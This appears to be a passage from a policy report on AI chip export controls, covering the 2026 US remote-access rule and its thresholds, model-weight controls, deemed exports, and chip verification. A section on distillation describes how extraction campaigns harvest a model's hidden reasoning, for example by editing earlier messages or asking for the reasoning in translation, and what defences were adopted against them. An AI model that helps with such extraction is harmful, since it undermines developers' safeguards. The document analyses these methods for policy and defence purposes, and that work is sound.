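Šefčovič could be right that nothing leaks even if American critics are also right that the rules let too much through. Leakage normally means that controlled goods reach people who aren't allowed to have them, whereas the main American complaint is about sales that European law permits. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that Chinese companies had legally bought $38 billion worth of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. The committee blamed differences between American, Japanese and Dutch rules, which let foreign companies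 sell to some Chinese factories that American companies could not supply.

The committee's figure doesn't separate equipment for AI chips from equipment for the cheap chips used in cars and washing machines, and most of the chips China makes are the cheap kind. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling by companies that expected tighter controls. The demand for equal treatment is poorly suited to lithography, because ASML has no American competitor there. It makes more sense for etching and deposition, where American companies compete with European and Japanese ones.

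### Testing the two claims

So far, "no leakage" may only mean that nobody has found any, but a fairly small audit could test the narrow version of Šefčovič's claim. Dutch officials have the license files, and ASML presumably knows from its service records where most of its machines are. An auditor could compare the two sets of records for every controlled immersion machine in China and visit a sample of the factories. The government could then publish the number of machines missing or in unauthorized hands without naming any customer.

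Used machines and parts are harder to check. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a working prototype of an EUV machine, although it had not yet produced usable chips. According to the report, former ASML engineers had worked on the prototype, and the laboratory had obtained parts from older ASML machines on secondary markets. All of this could have happened without a European exporter breaking a rule. But if the report is right, it is hard to defend a claim of "no leakage" for European technology in general, even if no complete controlled machine has gone missing.

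Testing the American case requires knowing how much of China's advanced chip production depends on machines and servicing that Europe still allows. Taking a Chinese chip apart can show which process made it, but not when the factory got its machines or who maintains them. Production records from SMIC and other foundries would help, but outsiders rarely see them. Another approach would be to compare China's production of advanced chips before and after the Netherlands restricted the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in 2024. If production kept growing at the same rate, the restriction may have come too late, stockpiled machines may have been enough, or those models may not have been what limited production. These explanations have different implications for the MATCH Act.

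The EU and the United States may not want the same result. The EU says it shares the American security aim, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). But Reiners argues that European governments have no interest in undermining China's AI sector as a whole, since Europe benefits when Chinese models compete with American ones. He also warns that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 with export controls on rare earths. Those controls hit European companies in a dispute that began with the United States.

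A servicing ban would probably do more immediate damage to Chinese chipmakers than a ban on new sales, because chipmaking machines drift out of alignment and need spare parts. It would also end visits by ASML's engineers, who can see whether a machine is still in the factory it was sold to.

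## Rented computing power in foreign data centers

A Chinese company that can't import advanced chips, or buy good enough ones at home, can rent them abroad. It opens an account with a data center in Malaysia, uploads its training data, trains a model on the H100s there and downloads it. Until 19 November 2026 this was generally legal, and nobody involved had to report it to BIS.

### Why renting was not exporting

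The EAR apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company in Hangzhou rents H100s in Johor, the chips stay in Johor, and only the customer's data and results cross the border. BIS therefore advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing fell outside the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a similar position on software. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without making an export, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

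The main limit on renting chips to Chinese companies was the catch-all control. In May 2025, BIS warned in a policy statement that supplying chips to a data center could require a license if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. The warning didn't cover ordinary commercial work, such as training a chatbot.

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company mentioned earlier, sold this kind of access to Chinese companies. If it did, some of those rentals may have been legal at the time.

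### How the new control works

BIS presented the November 2026 rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with the controls on physical shipments. The rule added a control on the end use of the chips, in a new section of the EAR (15 C.F.R. § 744.24), rather than declaring that renting is an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers controlled AI chips or servers now needs a license if they know that a data center in any foreign country will use them to provide "significant" computing power to or for certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

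The license requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad, because the EAR count a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item never leaves its rack. An operator in Johor that has served only Malaysian banks therefore needs a license to turn enough of its H100s over to a Chinese AI company. If the requirement covered only new deliveries, it would not achieve much, since Southeast Asian data centers already hold many chips.

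The license requirement depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, in the broad sense described earlier. A server builder can't claim not to know about a Chinese AI company if the operator's presentation to investors names that company as its main tenant. If the tenant signs up a year after a sale made without such knowledge, the duty falls on the operator.

The words "to or for" presumably cover a reseller in Dubai that passes capacity to a laboratory in Beijing, and a contractor that trains a model for the laboratory. The reference to headquarters is harder to apply. In 2023, PDD Holdings, which owns the shopping sites Pinduoduo and Temu, changed the head office address in its US filings from Shanghai to Dublin. Whether § 744.24 covers such a company depends on what BIS accepts as a headquarters.

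The duty to investigate customers' ownership is wider than the license requirement. An operator may have to find out that a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a customer, and then conclude that it needs no license because the customer's ultimate parent is in Japan.

### What counts as significant

Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the chips that count. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 H100s are below the threshold and 758 are above it. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the AI Diffusion Rule's quota of 790,000,000 TPP per country with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each, which is close to the H100's figure. The new threshold is about 1.5 percent of that quota.

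| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,990 | 2,404 | 301 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Different types of chips count toward the same total. A customer with 400 H100s and 200 B200s has about 13.5 million TPP, which is over the threshold, although neither group would be on its own.

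DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, the Chinese version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, 757 H100s could repeat the training in about five months. A Chinese developer can therefore stay under the threshold and still train a model that matches one of China's best from two years ago. The developer would struggle to train a leading model of 2026, which takes far more computing power, or to run the many experiments that come before a final training run.

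TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Renting 10,000 H100s for one week provides 1.7 million chip-hours and far exceeds the threshold, while renting 700 for a year provides 6.1 million and stays under it. A limit on total operations would track the size of a training run better, but the operator would know only afterwards that a customer had exceeded it.

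The control also covers only chips under 3A090 and the servers that contain them. Nvidia's H20 isn't covered, so a data center outside China could presumably rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers. The H20 is weak at training but good at running finished models, so leaving it out fits the rule's stated purpose, quoted by Johnson, of hindering companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced models. But for controlled chips the threshold applies to every use except recommender systems, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Singapore just to answer its customers' questions exceeds the threshold.

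### Linked data centers and split orders

An operator can't escape the threshold just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that has 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta for a Chinese customer needs a license if the two sites work as one system, but probably doesn't if they run separately. Most large cloud companies link their sites this way so they can move work to wherever there is room.

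In a shared pool, it can be hard to determine how many chips a customer can access. A customer might pay for 100 chips at a time but have its jobs sent to any of 5,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests that the industry comment to BIS on the threshold and the aggregation method.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies", which suggests a combined limit, while Wiley refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a limit per customer. If four unrelated Chinese customers each rent 200 H100s from one operator, their combined computing power is over the threshold but each customer's is well under it, so a cautious operator would use the combined total.

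Neither reading covers a customer that splits its order. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, without any operator reaching the 12,000,000 threshold. Slow links between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across all ten, but the company could run ten separate experiments or serve a finished model to millions of users. Bank customers can similarly try to avoid scrutiny by keeping each cash deposit just below the amount that triggers a report, but US law makes such splitting a crime in itself. Officials can also compare records across banks, whereas operators below the threshold don't have to send BIS anything about their Chinese customers.

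### Recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems mostly helps Chinese companies with large businesses abroad. ByteDance, for example, needs enormous computing power to choose videos for TikTok users in Indonesia or Brazil. Without the exemption, it would have needed BIS's permission to run an app that is legal in those countries.

An operator has trouble confirming that a customer uses rented machines only for the stated purpose. Operators that rent out whole machines usually can't see what software runs on them, and a cluster that trains a recommendation model during the day can train a language model at night. Network traffic and power use may give some hints, but the operator mostly has to rely on its contract and the customer's word. BIS may be counting on how much a company like ByteDance would lose if caught lying, but that threat would deter a small, little-known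 company less.

### Services that already existed

Operators that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. Reviewing a license application can take 90 days even without a backlog, so an operator that applied on the first day might still not have a decision when the period ends.

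According to Morrison Foerster, operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual, because breaking an export rule can normally lead to fines or prison. One likely reason is that an existing service can continue without anyone shipping a chip or putting it to a new use, so it is hard to say which export or transfer the license would permit. BIS can still refuse to let the operator have more chips.

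BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant "but contestable". Operators can point to two written opinions from BIS that the service wasn't subject to the EAR, and Wiley agrees that US controls did not bar it before November. But BIS did not promise in those opinions that every sale of chips to such a data center was lawful, and the May 2025 policy statement had warned suppliers about military customers. Until BIS or a court settles the question, operators have a reason to keep quiet about past rentals, even though BIS wants them to come forward and apply.

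The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August 2026 that officials were preparing the rule. This advance notice and the 90 days together gave customers about six months to adapt. They could hurry a training run and take the finished model home, though they couldn't stockpile rented computing power the way chipmakers stockpiled equipment before earlier controls.

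### What an operator has to find out, and what BIS learns

Before November, a data center operator mainly needed to know that a customer would pay its bills and wasn't on a sanctions list. Now it must also trace each large customer to its ultimate parent, check whether a reseller is buying for someone else, and add up the chips used by every customer with a Chinese parent across all linked sites. It must repeat the count whenever one of those customers asks for more chips. Cloud companies' billing systems already record the chips and hours used, but not who ultimately owns the customer.

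The license applications should give BIS its first systematic information about this market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS announced the rule without giving an estimate of the computing power involved. The 90-day deadline could produce a rough census, because every operator that wants to keep a large Chinese customer has to identify itself. But operators that drop these customers or ignore the rule won't file, so the applications will understate how much computing power Chinese companies were renting.

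Operators that use the recommender exemption will also have to file reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the reports on chips for American-owned buyers in the five high-risk countries are due monthly. Those reports cover deliveries, so they won't show that a buyer later rented the chips to a company from Shenzhen. The exemption for American buyers applies to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company that rents 758 H100s in Malaysia to that company appears to need a license under § 744.24 like anyone else.

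### Chips on American soil

The same customer can apparently rent the chips in Virginia without a license. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centers under both the Biden and Trump administrations. Section 744.24 doesn't change this, because a chip that stays in the United States isn't exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country.

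Treating American data centers differently from foreign ones has some justification, because US investigators can get a warrant for their records and the government can order them to cut off a customer the same day. But a model trained in Virginia is as dangerous as one trained in Johor, and BIS gets no routine reports of rentals at American sites either.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the export control law of 2018 to let BIS control remote access directly, meaning the use of a controlled item over a network from another location. BIS could then require a license for the rental, even for chips in the United States, without having to find a shipment or a change of use. The bill does not specify a threshold for the requirement, so it would leave open most of the questions about linked sites and split orders.

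### Can it work abroad?

BIS can't send inspectors into a Malaysian data center without the government's consent, and Malaysian officials have no duty to enforce American law. Singapore's response was noncommittal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) quotes two ministries saying they "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The ministries said they were consulting companies about the effect on business, but they did not offer to check any company's customers.

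BIS can withhold chips. An operator that loses access to Nvidia's next generation will soon have little to sell. Under the rule, operators also risk being added to the Entity List, and countries that tolerate evasion risk trade measures. These penalties should work well against established companies that plan to expand. A company that bought its chips in 2025 and has no plans to buy more has much less to fear, since H100s will be useful for years.

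Operators in friendly countries bear much of the burden. A Singaporean cloud company needs a license for its own new chips, has to investigate its customers, and may lose some of the largest. BIS has limited this burden by setting a threshold and exempting recommender systems, so the rule doesn't cover a customer that rents a few dozen chips. These limits do little to help a company that built a data center mainly for Chinese tenants.

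Moving the rental to another country doesn't help the customer, since § 744.24 applies worldwide and US law covers nearly every advanced chip through the foreign direct product rule. The realistic alternatives are Chinese chips, American sites, many small rentals, and smuggling. Smuggling is the worst of these for measurement because it removes the advantages of a rental, in which the chip stays in a known building, the operator logs its use, and someone can switch it off. By treating a large rental much like a purchase, BIS has removed one reason for Chinese companies to prefer renting, the more visible option.

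BIS also has to reconcile the rule with its own policy on chip sales. It will consider sales of tens of thousands of H200s to a single company in China, provided the buyer screens its customers to "prevent unauthorized remote access" (Federal Register, 2026). It has much less control over those chips than over 758 H200s in Johor. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls robustly, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

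## Model weights, technical knowledge and copying through model outputs

When a Chinese company finishes training a model on rented chips in Johor, it takes home a file of model weights, which is small compared with the resources used to make it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights). At 8 bits each, they would fill 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and takes about 40 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

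### What ECCN 4E091 covered

In January 2025, BIS created an export control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if training had taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, counted toward the total.

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 29,000 H100s a hundred days. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 percent as many operations.

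The license requirement applied to every destination, and officials would have applied a presumption of denial to all but the eighteen favored allies and partners. But companies from the United States and those allies and partners could have moved weights to their own sites almost anywhere without a license if they met certain security conditions. American developers need this exception because they keep copies of their models in foreign data centers to serve customers there.

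The control also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, so a company in Abu Dhabi could have needed a US license to send its own closed model to India.

BIS was this strict because anyone who gets the weights can copy them endlessly. A single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to build weapons. BIS did not restrict access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send questions to a model and receive answers without getting the weights.

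### Why published weights were exempt

The EAR generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, and BIS applied that principle to open-weight models. Sending a closed model's weights to a company in Brazil could require a license, but posting them on a public website did not, even though people in Brazil, China and Iran could then download them.

BIS also defended the exemption by arguing that the benefits of publishing model weights outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Publication lets independent researchers study a model's risks, and lets small companies build products such as translation software that the large developers might not make.

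A further exemption allowed the threshold to rise. BIS did not control closed weights if they were trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, because nobody would need to steal them. If a Chinese company had published a model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, closed American models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer have been controlled. Foreign developers could therefore have narrowed the American control by publishing better models.

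### The removal, and what applies now

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, when companies were due to start complying with it. As a result, no developer ever had to get a license under 4E091. BIS objected, among other things, that the rule would hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the risk-data company Kharon. This objection is about ranking countries and has little to do with model weights.

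In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the repeal as a formality that completed the 2025 decision. Morrison Foerster confirms that 4E091, the control on model weights, was among the parts removed. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its chip rules, which came from the same document, so it could have kept the control on weights too.

A general-purpose model's weights now presumably fall under EAR99, the residual category for ordinary goods. An American company needs a license to send closed weights to Iran, to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knows will use them for weapons or military intelligence. It apparently doesn't need one to send them to an ordinary commercial buyer in Shanghai. The EAR doesn't cover published weights. BIS still regulates some weights indirectly through conditions on chip licenses, including one that requires Nvidia to verify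 who receives models trained on rented H200s in China.

Under the EAR, sending a properly encrypted file abroad isn't an export if nobody intends to store it in an arms-embargoed country or Russia, but giving a foreigner the key can be. Making unencrypted software available for download abroad has long counted as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

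The European list of November 2025 does not include the weights of general-purpose models either, and the additions reported for November 2026 are hardware. The catch-all in Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation could cover weights intended for a weapons program. Article 5 could cover a model specially designed for covert surveillance if the national authority has warned the exporter that a government may use it for repression.

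### Knowledge that people carry

Both systems do control the knowledge needed to make advanced chips. A designer needs a license to email the plans for a chip like the H100 from California to Shenzhen, just as for shipping the chip itself.

US law also applies when the plans never leave the country. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If Nvidia hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa in Santa Clara, it needs a license before showing her controlled design files or explaining them to her. It doesn't need one if she has an American green card, or if she has since become a Canadian citizen and the technology can be exported to Canada without a license.

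For several common work visas, the employer has to state in the visa petition whether it needs a deemed-export license to share controlled technology with the worker. The government therefore has a record of who may see the technology, but not of what they learn. BIS waived the deemed-export requirement under 4E091 for employees of American and allied companies, so a Chinese citizen at an American AI laboratory could have worked with the most advanced model weights without a license.

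BIS also restricts help that Americans give abroad, including support for advanced Chinese chip factories. Within days of the chip factory restriction, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. In encryption, someone who uses American technology to help a foreign developer may need a license even when the underlying algorithm is public.

European law controls many of the same transfers, but based on where the knowledge goes rather than on the recipient's nationality. Emailing controlled technology out of the Union is an export, and so is putting it on a server for people outside the Union to read or describing it to them over the phone. European law has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a company in Eindhoven can usually show controlled files to a Chinese employee who lives there without a license, but she needs one to send them to a colleague in Shanghai.

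The nearest European counterpart is the control on technical assistance, which includes training and advice. It can apply to teaching a visitor from outside the EU, but only if the assistance relates to one of the dangerous uses in Article 4 and the provider knows of that use or the authorities have told them about it.

Both systems exempt most academic research. The EU exempts information in the public domain, the minimum information needed for a patent application, and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical goal. A Delft physicist's research on how tin plasma emits extreme ultraviolet light probably qualifies. Her work helping a company build a better light source probably doesn't, although the two projects may share equipment and students. The American exemption depends more on whether the researchers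 are free to publish, so applied work can qualify.

Governments seldom detect transfers of knowledge as they happen. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centers to a personal account, starting in 2022. They brought the case under trade secret law, which requires them to prove theft but not an export.

### Training one model on another's answers

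A developer can also copy abilities from a model without obtaining its weights or hiring anyone who built it. In distillation, the developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It typically works like this:

1. The developer collects questions on the skills it wants, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the model writes out first.
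3. It discards bad answers, for instance code that fails a test.
4. It trains its own model to predict each saved answer, one token at a time.

A model trained on a stronger model's outputs picks up some of the stronger model's skill, even though it has different weights and may have a different design. Companies routinely use this method to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model gives some indication of how well copying through model outputs works. DeepSeek trained a smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen-32B, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult high school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained Qwen-32B by large-scale trial and error, without R1's answers, the model solved 47 percent.

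Distilling someone else's model can break the owner's terms of service, but it generally doesn't break US export law, because BIS has not treated the use of hosted software as an export. Distillation therefore leaves no export license records, and nearly all the evidence of it comes from the companies that own the models.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Lawfare, a national security website, Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. None of the three Chinese companies had replied when TechInformed published its report.

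Anthropic then alleged in a letter to two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Lawfare dates the exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. If they were spread evenly, each account made about 26 a day, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary busy customer's use.

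Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures in September. The table shows the totals relayed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), divided by the length of each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
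| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. These counts also depend on which accounts Anthropic attributes to each company. If the count in the letter to the senators was complete up to 5 June, Alibaba's rate must have more than tripled afterwards to reach 151 million by the end of July. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic later connected many more accounts to Alibaba.

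The US government made its own accusations on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They described resellers called "transfer stations" that hide who is sending the queries. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but called it the core of these companies' development strategy.

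Some details in the advisory don't make sense. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The models they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025, so most of the listed models are too recent to have contributed to the original versions. The agencies may have meant later updates, which DeepSeek released under the same names. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive license. These errors make the advisory weak evidence for how any particular model was developed, though they don't refute its main accusation.

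China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. Fortune (2026) pointed to the difficulty of separating illicit distillation from standard industry practice. A Chinese company could have legitimate reasons to send an American model many questions, such as comparing it with its own. The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how many were used for training.

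Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. People familiar with Z.AI told The Business Times that the company had missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one of them partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. That explanation is the best support for Anthropic's case. It comes from a single anonymous source, but someone close to Z.AI has little reason to invent it.

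### Making distillation harder

The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent.

Those methods mostly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) describes the test behind this choice. Models trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored up to 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, while those trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Anthropic now stops new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier messages in a conversation, a way to extract hidden reasoning. It also blocks requests for the reasoning in another form,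 such as a translation. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it gave up meaningful revenue.

A 99 percent cut may still leave a distiller with plenty of data. One percent of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its own experiment. Matching a 2026 model probably takes more and better data than that experiment used, but the value of the data doesn't fall in proportion to its volume. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, a practice Martindale considers much harder to stop than direct attacks.

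*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cited these campaigns in arguing for tighter export controls. Limiting chips would make it harder to train on harvested answers, but wouldn't stop anyone from collecting them. Another proposal is to put the distillers on the Entity List. According to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China. As of October 2026, the government had not listed anyone over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

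Listing DeepSeek would cut it off from American goods and software and might scare away its business partners. It would do less to stop distillation, since DeepSeek could keep using hosted models through other people's accounts.

### What can be noticed, counted or undone

| Transfer | Who might notice | What they can count | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | anyone | downloads from the original site, but not later copies | almost nothing |
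| Stolen or privately sent weights | the developer, if it monitors large outgoing files | the first copy, at best | almost nothing |
| Know-how | the employer, often much later | visas, licenses and missing files | future help, but not what people have learned |
| Distillation | the model's owner, from its account records | exchanges it can attribute to someone | future access, but not answers already saved |

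Distillation leaves better records than the other transfers that developers try to prevent. It takes hundreds of thousands of requests, each logged by the model's owner, whereas a thief needs to copy a set of weights only once. But BIS doesn't routinely receive those logs, and each company sees only its own. If a distiller split its requests evenly among four American companies' models, each company could see only a quarter of them.

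A count of exchanges is also a much poorer measure of what crossed the border than a count of chips, because chips such as H100s have a known computing power. A thousand answers might teach a model something useful about attacking computer networks, or only how to write emails.

### Should governments control weights?

The case for a control is strongest for closed weights that a company deliberately sends abroad. There are only a few frontier developers, they know where their models are, and BIS could make adequate security a condition of the transfer. Officials would also learn from licenses or required reports which foreign buildings hold the most capable models. Without 4E091, BIS has no routine way of knowing this. The control itself would not prevent theft, though the security conditions might.

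Controlling publication is much harder to justify as long as foreign developers publish strong models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 condensed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. An American ban on publishing models weaker than Kimi K3 would keep nothing from China and would deprive American researchers and small companies of those models. A ban on publishing stronger models would at least delay their spread. Just Security, a law and policy forum, estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, which is a rough guide to how long the delay might last.

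Supporters of a ban can reply that a delay of a few months matters if defenders use it, for example to fix software flaws before criminals get a model that can find those flaws. Anthropic complains that the makers of distilled models have released them without safeguards to match the models' abilities. Open models have the same problem even if their developers add safeguards, because users can remove them.

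The US government tried to control something similar in the 1990s, when it required licenses to export strong encryption software but exempted printed books. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back in. The government gave up most of those controls in 2000. Weights are too large to print, and few organizations can produce the best ones, so a control on weights would be easier to enforce than the encryption controls were, but only until the weights are published.

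## Checking where exported chips are and who uses them

Nobody can count the copies of leaked model weights, but a chip is in only one place at a time, so an inspector can look for it or a server can check its identity over a network. Avellar and Grunewald call this work verification, which they define as gathering information that shows with high confidence whether someone has broken an export control. They ask whether an exported chip is still in an authorized place, whether the buyer is who it claims to be, and whether anyone is using the chip for a prohibited purpose.

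The table lists the methods they consider practical within about a year.

| Question | Method | What the checker needs | Main cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Document checks | invoices, waybills, receiving logs | staff time | low |
| Location | On-site inspection | a list of serial numbers and access to the building | travel and skilled staff | high |
| Location | Fixed cameras | secure cameras and a list of serial numbers | installation | medium |
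| Location | Video walkthrough | a live video link and a list of serial numbers | staff time on both sides | medium |
| Location | Random return requests | a registry of chips and owners | shipping, secure storage, trained embassy staff | high |
| Location | Delay checks | chips that can sign messages, and servers nearby | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus software | high |
| User | Enhanced customer checks | ownership records | screening software and staff | medium |
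| User | Audits of customer checks | the exporter's customer files | auditors' fees | medium |
| Use | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | business registries and accounts | local expertise | low |
| Use | Audits of cloud providers | allocation logs and bills | access to private records | medium |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments of how reliably each method would catch three kinds of opponent: well-funded buyers linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and professional smugglers. Nobody has tested most of these methods on AI chips.

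### What BIS can do itself

In 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of $191 million for licensing and enforcement across all dual-use items. It completed about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, a record at the time, across all industries and more than 60 countries. For years, a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If BIS devoted a tenth of its checks to AI chips, it could do about 150 a year worldwide.

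The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little, so they prefer methods that exporters or private auditors can carry out. BIS would accredit the auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by an exporter has a reason to be lenient, a risk BIS could reduce by assigning auditors itself.

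Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. This puts pressure on companies that want more American chips, but BIS still can't inspect a company if the government refuses to allow it.

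### Inspecting a data center

At the start of an on-site inspection, the company sends the inspectors its license, end-use statement, receiving logs, a map of its server racks and a list of serial numbers, along with the names and credentials of the staff who will show them around. The inspectors then go to the racks, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the list, and take photographs stamped with the time and place. Afterward, they write a report that BIS can use when deciding whether to renew a license.

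Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check labels for tampering and confirm that the machines run, given the alleged use of dummy servers mentioned earlier. For stronger proof, inspectors can verify a powered-on chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key, though this takes longer than reading a label.

Video checks cost less than visits because nobody has to travel. The auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera around the building. To make video harder to stage or fake with AI, the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code the auditor just read out. A secure camera can also sign its footage, so the auditor knows which device recorded it. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial camera with suitable certificates but couldn't confirm that it also records location and time. They rate both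 kinds of video check below a visit. That gap may widen because video generation has improved quickly.

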